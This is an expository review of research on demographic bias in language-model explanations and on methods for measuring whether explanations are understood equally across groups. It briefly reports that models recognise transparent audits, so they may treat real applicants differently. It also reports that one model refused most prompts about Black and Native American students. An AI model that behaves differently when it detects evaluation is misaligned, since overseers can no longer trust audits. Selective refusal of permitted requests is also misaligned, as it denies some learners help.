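An auditor can distinguish a group difference from ordinary variation between names by including several names from each group. Suppose the notices about a group A name and a group B name differ in length by 30 words on average. If the notices about two group A names differ by 28 words, nearly all of the gap is ordinary variation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends reporting this within-group difference, called the noise floor, along with the smallest effect the audit could have detected. In that study, which used six clinical cases, four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) showed no racial or sex difference that remained significant after statistical correction, and one apparent pattern came from a single name.

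Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a similar result on a larger scale. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction. They also planted artificial disparities to check their method, which measured the sizes correctly. When applicants appeared side by side, the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised transparent audits as audits, so they may treat real applicants differently.

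Both audits measured decisions or short structured answers, so they don't rule out gaps in longer explanations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists free-text answers among the next things to test, because a disparity may not show up in very short answers.

### Questions in African American English

The evidence that models respond to how people write is stronger, though it comes from older models. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, used mainly by Black Americans. In "He be working", for example, "be" shows that the action is habitual. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 2,850 exam questions from 57 subjects and 1,333 logic questions in both standard English and AAE.

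A language model converted the questions into African American English (AAE), following instructions that covered 11 grammatical features and excluded phonetic spellings such as "dat". AAE speakers rated a sample of the converted sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism. Converting the questions back into standard English gave 93.7% semantic equivalence, so small changes in meaning could explain part of any difference in accuracy.

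All seven models were less accurate on the AAE questions. The average drop was about 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 in logic. The explanations were also easier to read by the Flesch Reading Ease formula, on which higher scores mean shorter words and sentences:

| Model | Social science accuracy, standard → AAE | Reading ease, standard → AAE |
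|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.3% → 71.1% | 40.5 → 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% → 62.8% | 46.4 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% → 54.8% | 46.9 → 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.3% → 50.1% | 43.8 → 52.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 74.6% → 64.8% | 45.2 → 50.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6% → 61.3% | 51.6 → 62.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5% → 51.1% | 38.7 → 43.3 |

The explanations also differed in tone. Those for AAE questions contained more pronouns, more social words such as "friend" and more positive words such as "good". Those for standard English contained more words expressing certainty and fewer tentative words. When Zhou and colleagues asked each of 100 questions ten times, the answers to the AAE versions varied more.

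The loss of accuracy is clearly a disadvantage, but the simpler language may not be. Zhou and colleagues see it as a possible sign of oversimplification, but they did not test with readers whether the explanations were easier or harder to use. When they tried to close the gaps with a prompt that combined several strategies, GPT-4's accuracy gap fell from 10.7 to 4.8 points and its reading-ease gap from 8.0 to 2.5. But the reading-ease gap shrank mainly because the explanations for AAE questions became harder to read, with their score falling from 48.5 to 42.3. This would count as an improvement in an audit of quality parity, although some readers might find the new explanations less useful.

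### Choosing a difficulty level for a learner

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested whether models choose different explanations for people when the prompt states their identity. They gave a model several explanations of the same topic and asked it to choose the best one for, for example, a "low-income student". Most of the sets had five difficulty levels. One set came from a *WIRED* video series in which experts explain a subject to people ranging from a child to a fellow expert. The researchers tested nine models on 27 characteristics covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. If the label had no effect, a model would choose the same average level for everyone.

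The three models studied most closely (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) chose different levels for different groups within every category. On a set of news articles with three difficulty levels, GPT-4o gave easier texts to "female" students than to "male" ones, but harder texts to "physically disabled" students than to "able-bodied" ones. When the models wrote their own explanations, disabled students received simpler language instead, so the direction of a bias in one task does not reliably predict its direction in another.

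Some of the explanations contained open stereotypes. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student by describing friends trading apples and oranges, and to a high-income student by referring to international business. It also taught a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after God's resources. All the models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, even though the prompt was in English.

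Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation in more than 90% of prompts about "black" and "native american" students, compared with less than 20% for everyone else. Weissburg and colleagues excluded these refusals from the bias scores, so the scores don't reflect that some learners would have received no explanation.

The scores also don't show how large the differences were. Weissburg and colleagues subtracted the average level for each category, such as religion, and divided by the spread within it. In a category with only two members, this gives the same pair of scores whether the model chose levels 2.9 and 3.1 or levels 1 and 5. The scores can show a consistent preference, but they alone can't show whether a learner would notice it.

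Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, repeated the test as part of a benchmark that compares the fairness of models across nine areas of use. They used 928 items, each with five levels, and described the learner as male or female and as Western, Arab or Asian. The table shows the average deviation from the model's usual level, in standardised units, when the model acted as the teacher:

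| Model | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Explanations from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini varied little with gender but had the largest deviations for ethnicity. The only model built for extended reasoning, o4-mini, had one of the worst overall results on this task, although it did well on medical questions. Mekky and colleagues also report a "directional" bias, but they calculate it by subtracting the lowest score from the highest, so it is never negative and doesn't show which learners got the easier explanations.

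GPT-4.1 showed a clear gender difference when it played the teacher, but none when it played the student and chose an explanation for itself. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which a language model plays the reader.

A model that chose level 3 for everyone would score perfectly on this kind of test, even if level 3 suited nobody. To find out whether an explanation suits its reader, researchers have to ask people.

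### Readers' judgements and readability formulas

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) audited GPT-4's explanations using a collection of 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked GPT-4 to answer for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, participants read the explanations without knowing the intended level and judged which level each one suited. Three people rated each explanation, and the researchers used the majority judgement.

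People's judgements of an explanation's level matched the intended level about 50% of the time, where guessing among three levels would give about 33%. They judged most of the explanations to be suitable for high school. Explanations that the researchers collected from websites for 40 questions matched 79% of the time.

In a second study, adults at each level of education rated explanations for themselves. Joshi and colleagues counted an explanation as informative if it told the reader something new that they could connect to what they already knew. Participants received a harder version if the explanation contained nothing new, and an easier one if they could not connect the new material to what they knew. The test somewhat favoured GPT-4 because the study used explanations that the first group had judged to be at the right level. Even so, explanations from websites were informative about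 20% more often, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. People with graduate degrees in physics got an informative GPT-4 explanation meant for their level on only 19% of the questions.

Auditors often use readability formulas because they are much cheaper than studies like these. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

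"Excessive obligations in relation to income" has 6 words and 14 syllables, so the formula gives it a grade of about 14, or second-year university. "You owe too much compared with what you earn" has 9 words and 10 syllables and gets a grade of 1. That ranking makes sense, but the formula rates "Your file is thin" as even easier, and a first-time borrower may not know that "thin" is lenders' jargon for having too little credit history.

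Joshi and colleagues found that Flesch Reading Ease scores correlated with people's judgements, as did reading time and the share of words outside the 2,000 most common. The two other readability formulas they tried did not correlate significantly. GPT-4's explanations had average Flesch scores of 53.8 for elementary school, 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduates. These averages are in the right order, but the scores overlapped heavily, mostly between high-school and college difficulty. Explanations intended for people with an elementary education were therefore often too hard by this measure.

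Writing in AAE appears to have changed the difficulty of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations about as much as requesting a different school level did. Its explanations for AAE and standard English differed by 8.0 points, while the elementary and high-school explanations differed by 8.3. The comparison is rough because the questions and model versions were different.

### Adaptation and stereotyping

Some differences between explanations are useful. A borrower who asks for a notice in Spanish should get one, and someone who says they have never had a loan may need a definition of "credit history". Weissburg and colleagues point out that students, especially those from marginalised groups, tend to do better with teachers they can relate to. They leave open the question of when accommodation becomes stereotyping.

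It matters whether the information a reader supplies is relevant to the explanation. A reader who writes "I have never had a loan" indicates what they may not know, whereas one who writes "I am Hispanic" hasn't shown that they prefer Spanish. Some statements signal high status but also give information about the person's work that could legitimately change the answer. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being a vice-president of strategy at a consulting firm.

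Models can also guess wrong when readers say nothing about themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six frontier models making severe errors when guessing writers' ages from their writing. It used only three texts and had no human comparison, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. A model that simplified an explanation because of a wrong guess would fail even a reader whose group does prefer simpler explanations on average.

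An auditor should also check content separately from style. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) aims to remove differences in content quality between demographic groups. For a loan notice, that would mean that every version gives the same reasons, figures and options for appeal, including the deadline. A friendlier tone for some readers may still be reasonable.

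Whether a difference in wording helps is a question for recipients. Suppose a model writes notice e_A for group A and a simpler notice, e_B, for group B, with the same content. A researcher could give each notice to a random half of each group and test their understanding:

| | Understand e_A | Understand e_B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 70% |
| Group B | 60% | 75% |

In this invented result, each group does better with its own version, so the adaptation works on average. If group B had understood e_A better than e_B, the model would have simplified based on a false assumption. If both groups had understood e_B better, the lender should send e_B to everyone.

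An average benefit still doesn't justify assigning notices by group. In the table, 60% of group B understood the version written for group A, and some of them may have found the simpler version patronising or too vague to act on. The lender could avoid guessing by offering both versions to every applicant. The researcher could record which version people choose and whether they understand it.

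## Measuring understanding so that groups can be compared

Researchers have to decide what counts as understanding a notice before they can report what percentage of each group understood it. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) presents proposals from 20 researchers who met to design reusable experiments on explanations. They distinguish perceived understanding (how well people believe they understand a system) from actual understanding (how accurate that understanding is). They recommend measuring both, because people who misjudge their own understanding may rely on the system too much or too little.

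For the notice to the 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, an evaluator might use items like these:

| Outcome | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | With everything else unchanged, what account balance would have led to approval? | Correct if the reader answers $14,000 |
| Prediction | Another applicant has the same details but $15,000 in her account. Will the model approve her? | Correct if the answer matches the model's output |
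| Error detection | Your account held $14,500 when you applied. Is anything wrong with this notice? | Correct if the reader points to the $4,000 |
| Appropriate reliance | For a loan officer: would you approve this applicant? Would you change your answer after seeing the model's recommendation and reasons? | Good if the officer follows correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones |
| Knowing how to contest | The balance in the notice is wrong. What would you do about it, and by when? | Correct if the reader names the right office, evidence and deadline |
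| Self-reported understanding | "I understand why the lender refused my application." | Agreement from 1 to 7 |
| Satisfaction | "The notice gave me enough detail." | Agreement from 1 to 7 |
| Perceived fairness | "The lender treated me fairly." | Agreement from 1 to 7 |

### Questions with right answers

Comprehension questions can cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do in another case. Stumpf and colleagues take these three levels from research on how people keep track of complex situations. They advise analysing questions individually instead of only adding up the correct answers. Two groups could have the same total even if most people in one group understood the reason for a refusal but not how to remedy it.

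Guessing makes differences between groups look smaller. If readers who don't know the answer choose at random among four options, a score of 80% means that about 73% knew it, and a score of 60% means that about 47% did. The 20-point gap in scores therefore reflects a 27-point gap in knowledge.

A prediction task tests whether readers can apply what they have learned. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), for example, participants predicted an AI system's decisions and then rated how relevant each feature had been.

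An evaluator of the loan notice could include a feature that the model ignores, to see whether readers wrongly think it affected the decision. Some questions should have "the notice doesn't settle this" as the correct answer, such as whether the 32-year-old will be approved at 34 with a higher income and $14,000.

People can also predict well without the explanation. Someone who has had several loans may already know that a low balance counts against an applicant. If group A has more people like this, its higher score may have little to do with the notice. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the results with those of people who received no explanation or a different one.

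Tests of error detection need correct notices as well as faulty ones, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every error. Suppose group A objects to 70% of faulty notices and 20% of correct ones, while group B objects to 80% and 60%. Group B catches more errors but is much worse at telling faulty notices from correct ones.

Reliance raises a similar problem. One Dagstuhl design asks nurses which of ten patients should get the only free intensive-care bed. They choose once alone and again after seeing an AI system's ranking, which is correct in 80% of cases. Some nurses see only the ranking, and others also see one of two kinds of explanation. Stumpf and colleagues would report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. In a lending version with yes-or-no decisions, officers who accepted every recommendation would be right 80% of the time. Officers who accepted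 90% of the correct recommendations and rejected half of the incorrect ones would be right 82% of the time. The totals are close, but only the second group would catch any of the model's errors.

The Dagstuhl proposals do not define a measure of whether people can contest a decision, although a reader may fully understand it and still not know where to send a complaint. An open question about how to complain works better than a list of options, which could give away the answer. A reader who answers correctly knows what to do but might still not do it.

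### Why self-reports mislead

Ratings are quick to collect, and researchers often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) introduced. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, including that the explanations are complete, useful and sufficiently detailed. None of them tests whether the reader has understood correctly. *Metrics for Explainable AI* reports that eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations in one of the original checks of the scale. That is far too few people to show whether the scale works the same way for different groups.

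Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach point out in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that people who misunderstand a technology may not notice that anything is missing. Their questionnaires measure how transparent a technology seems and how much transparency people want, and these two ratings were unrelated in all three of their studies. Two groups could therefore understand a notice equally well but differ in satisfaction because one wanted more detail. To test whether users actually understand a technology, the researchers recommend separate knowledge questions.

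Fairness ratings also depend on the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which whether the outcome was favourable affected fairness ratings more than the style of explanation did. If the lender refuses group B more often, group B's average rating may be lower even if the notices are equally good. Comparing only refused applicants would remove this problem.

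Some questionnaires mix understanding with approval. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that 1,440 people used to rate features used in lending, hiring and medicine, such as debt and credit score. One part covers whether people know what a feature means. The other covers the feature's relation to the outcome and includes the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." An applicant who understands exactly how the lender uses her debts, but objects to it, would score lower on that part.

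Self-reports are still useful alongside a test. Stumpf and colleagues suggest asking people how confident they are in each answer. If both groups answer 60% of questions correctly but one group is much more confident, its members may be more likely to act on a misunderstanding.

### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. This doesn't mean that the groups have equal scores, only that a comparison of their scores is meaningful. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the usual test, which starts from a model of how people answer each item:

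y = ν + λη + ε

Here η is the quality that the questionnaire should measure, such as how well people feel they understand the notice, and y is the answer to one item. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one point. The intercept ν is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is random error. Researchers then check how much of this is the same in every group:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
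|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure, meaning which items measure which quality | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly the quality is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The structure, loadings and intercepts | Group averages |

At each step, researchers force more of the model to be equal across groups and check whether it fits the answers much worse. They commonly accept a drop of about 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a good fit. Full invariance is rare in surveys. Some researchers consider two items with equal loadings and intercepts enough to compare averages, but results from simulation studies conflict on whether this is safe.

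Suppose both groups feel they understand the notice equally well, with an average η of 6 out of 10, and rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. In group A, ν is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the average answer is 4. Members of group B tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises ν to 2 and their average answer to 5. An evaluator who compared the averages would conclude that group B understood the notice better.

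Suppose instead that group B avoids the ends of the scale, with ν at 2.5 and λ at 0.25. Its average answer is 4, the same as group A's. If a better notice raises η from 6 to 8 in both groups, group A's average rises to 5 but group B's only to 4.5. The notice therefore appears to have helped group B half as much, even though it helped both groups equally.

Comparing gains in an experiment therefore removes the effect of a constant tendency to agree, but not the effect of unequal loadings. The tendency affects the ratings of both notices equally, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one rating from the other.

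The invariance test can also miss a bias that affects all items equally, because it compares items with one another. If people in group B add a point to every answer and the loadings are similar, this appears in the model as a real difference in η, and the questionnaire passes. Including statements with the opposite meaning, such as "I don't know why the lender refused me", helps reveal a general tendency to agree.

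Comprehension tests avoid most problems of answering style, but their questions can be biased too. If readers in group B get a question wrong more often than readers in group A who did equally well on the rest of the test, the evaluator should check the question's wording. The test should measure the effect of difficult words in the notice, but not of difficult words that appear only in the question.

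### Whether explanation scales have passed the test

There is little evidence that ratings of explanations are comparable between groups. Questionnaire developers more often check whether the items belong together in the sample as a whole, as *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) did. Questionnaires can fail even this check. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most common questionnaire on trust in AI with 1,485 people and found that it measured trust and distrust separately, rather than the single quality its designers had assumed.

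Translating a questionnaire can also make scores harder to compare. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the System Causability Scale, a ten-item measure of explanation quality, and checked the translation with content ratings and interviews. They dropped one item, so Italian and English totals are not directly comparable. Their checks can reveal confusing wording but don't test whether equal scores mean the same thing in both languages.

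The closest test of invariance comes from robotics. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, gave a questionnaire to 901 people in English, German or Italian. Seven of its 26 items concern the robot's explanations. The structure and loadings were similar across languages, but they concluded that the intercepts differed. Their table shows no change in CFI at that step, which would normally count as a pass, but the chi-square values in the same table imply a fall of about 0.013, which supports their conclusion. German participants rated the robot as slightly more transparent than English-speaking participants, but this could reflect a difference in how they used the items.

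Rossberg and colleagues left invariance testing to future work, and Hein and colleagues did not examine cultural differences. Invariance tests of questionnaires on related subjects have had mixed results. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports equal intercepts across groups defined by gender, field of study and whether students were the first in their family to attend university. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a one-factor scale of support for military AI had equal loadings but unequal intercepts across nine countries.

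A questionnaire that passes an invariance test for one grouping may fail it for another. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* found invariance between men and women in a questionnaire about confidence in using AI. Between people with low and high knowledge of AI, the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by 0.009, just within the usual limit, but some loadings in the low-knowledge group were negative. In that group, agreeing with those items went with less confidence, while in the high-knowledge group it went with more. Evaluators should therefore inspect the loadings as well as the overall fit. For explanations, differences in knowledge may matter more than differences in gender.

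### How many people a comparison needs

The Dagstuhl designs mainly compare explanations with one another. To find out whether an explanation helps two groups equally, a researcher can randomly assign half of each group to an old notice and half to a new one, which makes four cells. Suppose these are the shares who pass a comprehension test:

| | Old notice | New notice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
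| Group A | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Group B | 45% | 60% | 15 points |

The gains differ by 15 points. With n people in each cell and a pass rate of p, the standard error of that difference is:

SE = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n], summed over the four cells

With 100 people per cell, the standard error is √[(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.2475 + 0.24) / 100], or about 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 34 points, so a study of 400 people could not rule out equal gains. If the true difference were 15 points, a study this size would detect it only about 35% of the time.

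Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8975 / 0.15² ≈ 313 people per cell

That is about 1,250 people in total. Detecting group A's own gain of 30 points would take only about 36 people per cell. Detecting a 7.5-point difference in gains would take roughly four times as many people as detecting a 15-point difference.

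In small studies, testing each group's gain separately can also mislead. With 100 people per cell, group A's gain would almost certainly be statistically significant, but group B's would not be about 43% of the time. An evaluator might then report that the notice works only for group A, although it helps both. The correct test compares the two gains directly.

More elaborate designs need more participants. The Dagstuhl proposal for a hiring system has six interface designs, so testing each with two groups would require 12 cells, or more than 3,700 people at 313 per cell. The proposal suggests having online participants play job applicants, and *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) found that such stand-ins are common in this research. Online stand-ins make large samples affordable, but only for groups whose members join online panels.

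### What should be equal

The new notice fails a standard of equal gains, because group A gained twice as much as group B. But equal gains preserve any existing gap. If group B had also gained 30 points, it would have reached 75% and still been behind group A. Equal gains can also be impossible, since a group that starts at 80% can't gain 30 points.

A standard of equal levels ignores the starting point and compares 80% with 60%. By this measure the new notice is worse because the gap grew from 5 to 20 points, even though both groups understand more than they did before. Testing this gap requires fewer readers, about 79 per group, all given the new notice, but the result doesn't show how much of the gap the notice caused.

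The evaluator could instead set a minimum. If at least 70% of each group must pass, group A meets the standard but group B doesn't. A stricter version would require every reader to know a few essentials, such as the main reason for the refusal and how to challenge it. This draws attention to individuals hidden by group averages. With 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, 180 people in group A and 40 in group B would not adequately understand the new notice. The lender might have to offer them a phone call, since no single notice is likely to work for everyone.

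Equality is also open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The lender could equalise the levels by making the notice vaguer until only 60% of group A understood it. Twenty of every 100 readers in group A would lose out, and nobody in group B would gain. Reducing group A's level to 65% would equalise the gains, again without helping group B. A minimum gives the lender no reason to make the notice vaguer, although it permits large gaps above the threshold.

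A rule against lowering any group's level would prevent levelling down, but it could also block worthwhile changes. For example, it would block another notice that lowered group A from 80% to 78% but raised group B from 60% to 75%.

The objection is weaker when applicants compete with each other. If the lender reviews only the first 50 appeals each month, group A's better understanding could help its members take most of those 50 places. Reducing that advantage would then help group B, though reviewing more appeals would help both groups.

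## Controlled experiments on who benefits from explanations

In a controlled experiment on explanations, researchers randomly assign participants to receive different versions. With enough participants, the people who get each version are similar on average, so if one version leads to better understanding, the explanation is the likely cause. To learn whether explanations work equally well for everyone, researchers also have to check whether this effect is larger for some groups than for others.

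### Differences in scores and differences in effects

Suppose everyone in a study reads the same loan notice, and 80% of graduates but only 60% of non-graduates understand why the lender refused the loan. This result doesn't show whether the notice helped both groups equally. If 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates would have guessed the reason without it, the notice raised understanding by 30 percentage points in both groups. If 80% and 40% would have guessed it, the notice helped only the non-graduates.

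To separate these possibilities, researchers have to compare gains between groups, as in the previous section's test of an old and a new notice. Statisticians call a difference in gains an interaction, meaning that the effect depends on the reader's group. None of the experiments below had the roughly 1,250 participants that the earlier loan example needed to detect a 15-point difference in gains.

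Researchers often test whether groups of people rate automated decisions differently, which is simpler than testing whether they benefit differently from explanations. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants read about a person who was refused a loan and saw one of four styles of explanation. One research question was whether knowledge of AI affects how fair and trustworthy people find automated decisions. The answer could show that people who know more about AI give lower ratings, but not that they gain more from one style of explanation than from another.

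The result of even a well-designed comparison can depend on how the benefit is measured. Suppose a new notice raises the share of people who understand from 20% to 40% in group A and from 40% to 60% in group B. Both groups gain 20 points. The share who understand doubles in group A but rises by only half in group B, while the share who misunderstand falls by a quarter in group A and by a third in group B. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore make either group look like the main beneficiary.

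Researchers also can't randomly assign people to groups such as graduates and non-graduates. If non-graduates gain less from a notice, the cause could be their reading skills, their experience of credit or how much time they had. Some researchers therefore study these factors directly.

### Revising explanations with GenderMag

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI team's explanations worked better after the team revised them using GenderMag (Gender-Inclusiveness Magnifier). GenderMag is a method for finding parts of a software product that suit some ways of solving problems better than others.

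GenderMag represents the range of problem-solving styles with three fictional users:

| Style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Avoids it | Tolerates it |
| Confidence with computers | Lower | Medium | Higher |
| Reason for using technology | To complete a task | To complete a task | Interest in the technology |
| Gathering information | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Selective |
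| Learning | Follows a process | Tinkers and reflects | Tinkers, sometimes too much |

Abi's styles are statistically more common among women and Tim's among men, but evaluators look only at the styles, not at anyone's gender. They choose one persona and walk through a task step by step. At each step they ask:

1. Will Abi have formed this goal as a step towards her overall goal?
2. Will she know what to do?
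3. If she does the right thing, will she know that she did and that she is making progress?

If the answer is no because of one of Abi's styles, the evaluators record an "inclusivity bug" and design a fix for that style. In a walkthrough of the loan notice, they might find that Abi wants to see every factor before deciding whether to appeal, but the notice lists only four.

The AI team's prototype showed two AI agents playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. Three charts explained one agent's moves by showing its rating of each square, which was its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. After walking through the prototype as Abi, the team made 13 changes, nine of them to the explanations. Participants later mentioned two of these most often. One showed the exact chances of a win, loss or draw when the user pointed at a square's rating, and the other listed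 the agent's five highest-rated squares for its previous move.

Hamid and colleagues recruited 69 people with no background in AI, most of them students at one university. Of these, 34 used the old version and 35 the new one. The researchers randomised 17 sessions of two to six people, rather than individuals, so anything unusual about a session could have affected several people's results. The three main claims rest on different measures:

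| Claim | Measure | Old version | New version | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding improved | Average mental-model score | 109.1 | 129.1 | p = 0.049, one-tailed |
| Predictions got worse | Average prediction error | 0.113 | 0.126 | p = 0.089 |
| The gender gap shrank by 45% | Men's median mental-model score minus women's | 44 points | 24 points | No test of the change |

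Hamid and colleagues scored participants' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system worked, by looking for particular statements in their written answers. A participant gained 15 points for each correct remark that the agent ignored its opponent's moves, and lost 15 for each claim that the agent could learn. Because repeated remarks counted each time, the score partly reflects how much people wrote. Participants with the new version also tended to mention the explanations more often (18.8 times on average, compared with 15.3).

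The evidence of better understanding is weak. Hamid and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect only improvement, and justified it by noting that earlier GenderMag research had consistently found benefits. A two-tailed test, which can also detect harm, would give a p-value of about 0.10.

The new version may have made participants' predictions worse. Before each move, participants guessed which square the agent would choose. Their error was the difference between the agent's rating of that square and its rating of the square it chose. Error was higher with the new version, though the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers found a likely cause in the new version's list of five squares, which described the previous move. Participants who had the list chose from those squares more often, even when the game had changed. On one move, the right answer was not on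 the list, and only 8 of the 35 people with the new version predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the old one.

Hamid and colleagues suggest that the changes taught people facts about the agent but not how to apply them. Similarly, a loan applicant might understand exactly why the lender refused her last time and still misjudge her next application, as in the earlier example of the 32-year-old who planned to reapply at 34.

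### The 45% reduction in the gender gap

Women's average mental-model score rose from 99.1 with the old version to 127.5 with the new one, a statistically significant increase on a one-tailed test. Men's scores rose less, and their increase was not significant. As with the two groups of loan applicants in the previous section, these results do not establish that women benefited more.

The size of the reduction also depends on the choice of average. The 45% figure compares medians. The published means imply that everyone except these women scored about 120 with the old version and 131 with the new one, so the gap in means fell from about 21 points to 3, or by 85%. The 85% figure includes five people whom Hamid and colleagues left out when they compared women and men, but adding so few people does not make the percentage reliable.

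If the other participants' scores varied about as much as the women's, the 18-point reduction in the gap between means has a margin of error of roughly 36 points in either direction, so the new version could have closed the gap completely or made it wider.

The results by problem-solving style are closer to the team's goal. People with mostly Abi-like styles scored an average of 112.8 with the old version and 141.1 with the new one. Tim-like participants gained less on each of the five styles, though the team again did not test the difference. Since 67% of the women and 43% of the men had mostly Abi-like styles, a lender that revised its notices only for women would miss many men with the same needs.

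### Education

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the importance of each feature to the model overall
- a chart of how the prediction changed with two features
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree

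For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, a chart of two features shows what happens when they change, but not whether they matter more than the other five features.

Participants were much better at reading what an explanation contained than at noticing what it left out. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, accuracy was 85% for the chart, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. When it didn't, accuracy was highest for the counterfactual, at only 39%. For feature importance and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who recognised they couldn't.

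Education made a modest difference. Each step up a five-level education scale was associated with 0.33 more correct answers out of eight, so a person with a graduate degree would get about one more answer right than someone who had only finished high school. The sample contains little information about people with less schooling, because 64% had at least a bachelor's degree and only four had not finished high school.

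This result shows that more educated people scored higher, not that they gained more from the explanations. Nobody answered the questions without an explanation, and the analysis of education combined all four kinds of explanation. Comparing the education gap for each kind would be more useful to a lender, because it could reveal a format that less educated people understand nearly as well as everyone else.

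Experience predicts understanding less reliably than Xuan and colleagues suggest. Participants who had taken part in similar studies had almost the same average score as the others (2.50 and 2.51 out of 4). The paper reports that experienced participants understood more of what the explanations contained, but this result comes from a statistical model in which the effect of experience varies with education, so it doesn't apply to the average participant.

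Lünich and Keller randomly varied their decision trees. Their sample of 1,047 participants was the largest here, but all were students, so the researchers could not compare them with less educated people.

### Knowledge of the subject

Experiments on expertise have had mixed results. Hamid and colleagues describe one by Wang and Yin, who compared four kinds of explanation. On tasks that participants felt they knew more about, feature importance and counterfactual explanations improved their measured understanding. On tasks they knew less about, explanations didn't improve their understanding or trust. Other differences between the tasks could explain this result.

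In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, people played a game with an AI assistant. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) reports that the assistant's explanations were useful only to players who said they were not very good at the game, and had no effect on overconfident players.

Both results could be correct. A reader may need some knowledge to understand an explanation, but someone who feels certain of the answer may ignore it. In lending, a first-time borrower might not know what "credit utilisation" means, while an experienced one might assume the notice contains nothing new. An experiment that divided readers only into novices and experts could miss one of these problems, so experiments would have to measure knowledge and confidence separately.

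### Need for cognition and reading ability

Need for cognition is a person's inclination towards effortful thinking. Conati and colleagues measured it, along with ten other characteristics, in a study of software that teaches students an algorithm for solving problems with many constraints. When the software predicted that a student was learning poorly, it offered a hint. Some students could also click a button to see why they had received the hint and how the software had chosen it.

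Conati and colleagues recruited 72 people but excluded 25 who never received a hint, leaving 30 with access to explanations and 17 without. Six of the 30 never opened an explanation and were left out when the effects were measured, so these comparisons are between 24 people with access and 17 without. This makes the comparison less fair, because the 17 probably include some people who would also have ignored the explanations.

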